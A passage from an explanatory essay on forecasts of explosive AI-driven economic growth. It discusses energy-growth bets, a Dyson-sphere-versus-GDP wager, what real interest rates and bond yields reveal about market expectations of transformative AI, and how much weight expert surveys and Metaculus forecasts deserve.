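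Erdil's date implies average growth of about 4.5% a year from 2023, the pace of the 1960s, but he didn't necessarily expect steady growth at that rate. He gave a one-in-five chance that AGI would take more than 175 years, which pushes his median date for energy far into the future.

He said he generally distrusted arguments with "wild conclusions". He wrote that one could tell convincing stories both for and against a thousandfold rise within 10 or 20 years, and that he found it hard to judge between them. One of the others replied that models and debates were a better guide than how strange a conclusion sounded. They then moved on to the question about jobs, so the dialogue contains almost nothing about power stations, factories or materials.

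One reader later put the chance of a thousandfold rise in energy production within 10 to 20 years below 0.1%, because the last tenfold rise had taken a century and a large power plant takes five to ten years to build. Another replied that past growth was a poor guide to an economy designed by a million superintelligences that controlled a whole country. A third argued that AI has no hands to build with, and that the Manhattan Project would have needed about four years to build the first atomic bomb even if it had started with complete blueprints.

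None of them claimed there was too little energy to collect. Even the reader who gave odds of less than 0.1% had calculated that about 20 million square kilometres of efficient solar panels in space would be enough. The disagreement was about how soon machines could replace human builders and how quickly those machines could multiply.

In January 2025, Vasco Grilo proposed a bet on the forecast. If energy use grew at a constant rate from 2023 to reach a thousand times its starting level in 2031, it would be about 32 times higher by 2027. Grilo offered to pay Kokotajlo €10,000 if it rose by more than that. Kokotajlo declined because he expected nearly all the growth to come after AGI, and his forecast for 2027 was the same as Grilo's. The 1.3% rise in energy demand in 2025 is therefore not evidence against his forecast.

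### A Dyson sphere or a fivefold rise in GDP

Another LessWrong user bet Professor Gabe Weil that humanity would have a Dyson sphere before real GDP rose fivefold. Under the bet's terms, a power supply of 17 million TW qualifies as a Dyson sphere. That is about a hundred times the sunlight reaching Earth and nearly a million times present energy use, but only about one part in 22 million of the Sun's output. To win, the user needs energy use to double about twenty times before GDP completes the roughly 2.3 doublings that make a fivefold rise. At the 3.2% average growth rate of the United States since 1929, that rise in GDP would take about 51 years.

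This sounds absurd, and one reader objected that building the sphere would raise GDP far more than fivefold. That depends on the weak links discussed earlier. If people must still do work that makes up 5% of costs, and the elasticity of substitution is 0.5, GDP rises fivefold once machine-made output has risen only about sixfold, so Weil would win easily. With an elasticity of 0.3, which Jones and Tonetti prefer, GDP could never rise fivefold if inputs making up more than about 2.3% of costs were permanently fixed in quantity, and the sphere could come first.

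The choice of prices also matters, because at today's prices the extra energy alone would raise GDP more than fivefold long before the sphere was finished. The two bettors could therefore agree on how many solar collectors had been built and still disagree about who had won. Weil would also win if there were no explosion and ordinary growth continued for half a century.

### What interest rates should show

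Kokotajlo also turned down a bet on superintelligence by the end of 2028, because money before AGI was worth much more to him than money afterwards, and he could get better terms from an ordinary loan. For the same reason, his family hadn't paid off its student loans, and he had chosen the longest possible financing for his car.

If most investors thought this way, interest rates would rise. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023), in *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing*, proposed using this as a test of what markets expect. People who expect to be much richer have less reason to save and more reason to borrow. People who expect AI to kill everyone also have little reason to save. In both cases, borrowers have to offer more to attract lenders. In the simplest model,

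*r* = ρ + θ*g*

where *r* is the real interest rate, meaning the rate after inflation, and *g* is the expected growth of consumption. As in Binder's calculation of saving, ρ is how much people discount the future and θ is usually between 1 and 2. If everyone expected consumption to grow by 30% a year, real rates would have to exceed 30%.

Long-term real interest rates have been far below that. Chow and colleagues concluded that either transformative AI was unlikely within 30 to 50 years or markets were badly underestimating how soon it would come.

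But the test is much weaker if investors think explosive growth is merely possible. Suppose they give it a 10% chance, and it would make them so rich that a bond repaid in thirty years would be almost worthless to them. They would pay about 10% less for the bond, which raises its annual yield by only 0.35 percentage points. A 25% chance would add about one point, and a 50% chance 2.3 points. Low rates are therefore good evidence that investors don't confidently expect explosive growth, but not that they dismiss the possibility.

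Christensen and Rudebusch (2026), in *Can Fiscal, AI, or Monetary News Explain the Rise in r\*?*, report that many estimates of America's natural interest rate, the real short-term rate expected once temporary shocks have passed, have risen by about one percentage point since 2020. To test whether AI was the cause, they added up the changes in four estimates during three-day periods around major AI news. The estimates fell by a total of 0.23 to 0.35 percentage points. News about government deficits explained about a fifth of the overall rise, and they call the rest a puzzle.

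*Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (Andrews and Farboodi, 2026) found that yields on long-term US government bonds fell around 30 major model releases between November 2022 and December 2025. At some maturities, the average fall was more than 0.1 percentage points and lasted about six weeks. Yields fell most around releases that led forecasters to expect general AI sooner.

This is the opposite of what the simple theory predicts for good news about growth. Taken literally, the model that Andrews and Farboodi use implies that an average release lowered either expected annual consumption growth by about 0.05 percentage points or the yearly chance of an extreme outcome such as extinction by about 0.1 percentage points. If the effects on growth added up, thirty releases would have lowered expected growth by about 1.5 percentage points, which is hard to believe.

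Interest rates could be low even if investors expect AI to bring rapid growth. AI might enrich shareholders while the people who buy safe bonds expect to become poorer. Wealthy owners might save most of their gains and buy more bonds, or faster growth might make government debt safer. Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026) quotes the abstract of a model in which growth rises from 2% to 11% while the safe interest rate falls almost to zero. If that model is right, low rates are very weak evidence of what growth investors expect. In 2023, Erdil similarly said it was hard to tell what market prices would look like if investors expected AGI soon.

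Officials at the Federal Reserve, America's central bank, don't agree either. Michael Barr, one of its governors, raised his estimate of the natural rate because he expects AI to increase productivity and the demand for capital. The Fed's chair, Kevin Warsh, argues that AI will hold down inflation and so allow lower interest rates.

The test also concerns consumption rather than energy. If robots built solar farms very quickly but the things people buy improved slowly, the simple formula would not require high interest rates. Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) makes the related objection that economic growth "is not really one thing".

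### How much weight forecasts deserve

Only about 3% of the experts invited by Karger and colleagues completed the survey, which took eight hours on average. The economists who completed it were younger and more often European than those invited, and only two came from the group of well-known economists. Adjusting for experience and region hardly changed the results, but no adjustment can show how people unwilling to spend eight hours on the survey would have answered. The named forecasters are also a selected group, since people who find explosive growth plausible are probably more likely to spend years studying it.

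Small changes in a question can also change the answer. Andrews and Farboodi sorted model releases into good and bad news using forecasts on the website Metaculus for one definition of general AI. Judged by forecasts on other questions about AI's abilities, even the "bad" releases seem to have been good news on average. Forecasts also change a lot over time. According to O'Neill and colleagues, the median Metaculus date for the first general AI system moved from 2062 in 2020 to 2032 in April 2026.

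Nobody has a track record of predicting explosive growth, because it has never happened. The superforecasters earned their name mostly on geopolitical questions that resolved within a few years. The 2023 dialogue gives a small test of forecasts about AI. Erdil's median scenario had AI perhaps winning gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students, within five years, and it took less than two. In a later comment on Habryka's dialogue, Cotra wrote that AI had improved almost twice as fast as she expected on tasks lasting a few hours. But the AI assistants she had expected by then, which could book flights and do the shopping, hadn't arrived. Her errors give some support to both camps, since abilities came sooner than she expected and everyday use came later.

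The next few years of growth figures won't show which group in the survey understands AI best. The groups' overall median forecasts for growth up to 2030 differ by only 0.1 points, much less than growth normally varies from one year to the next.
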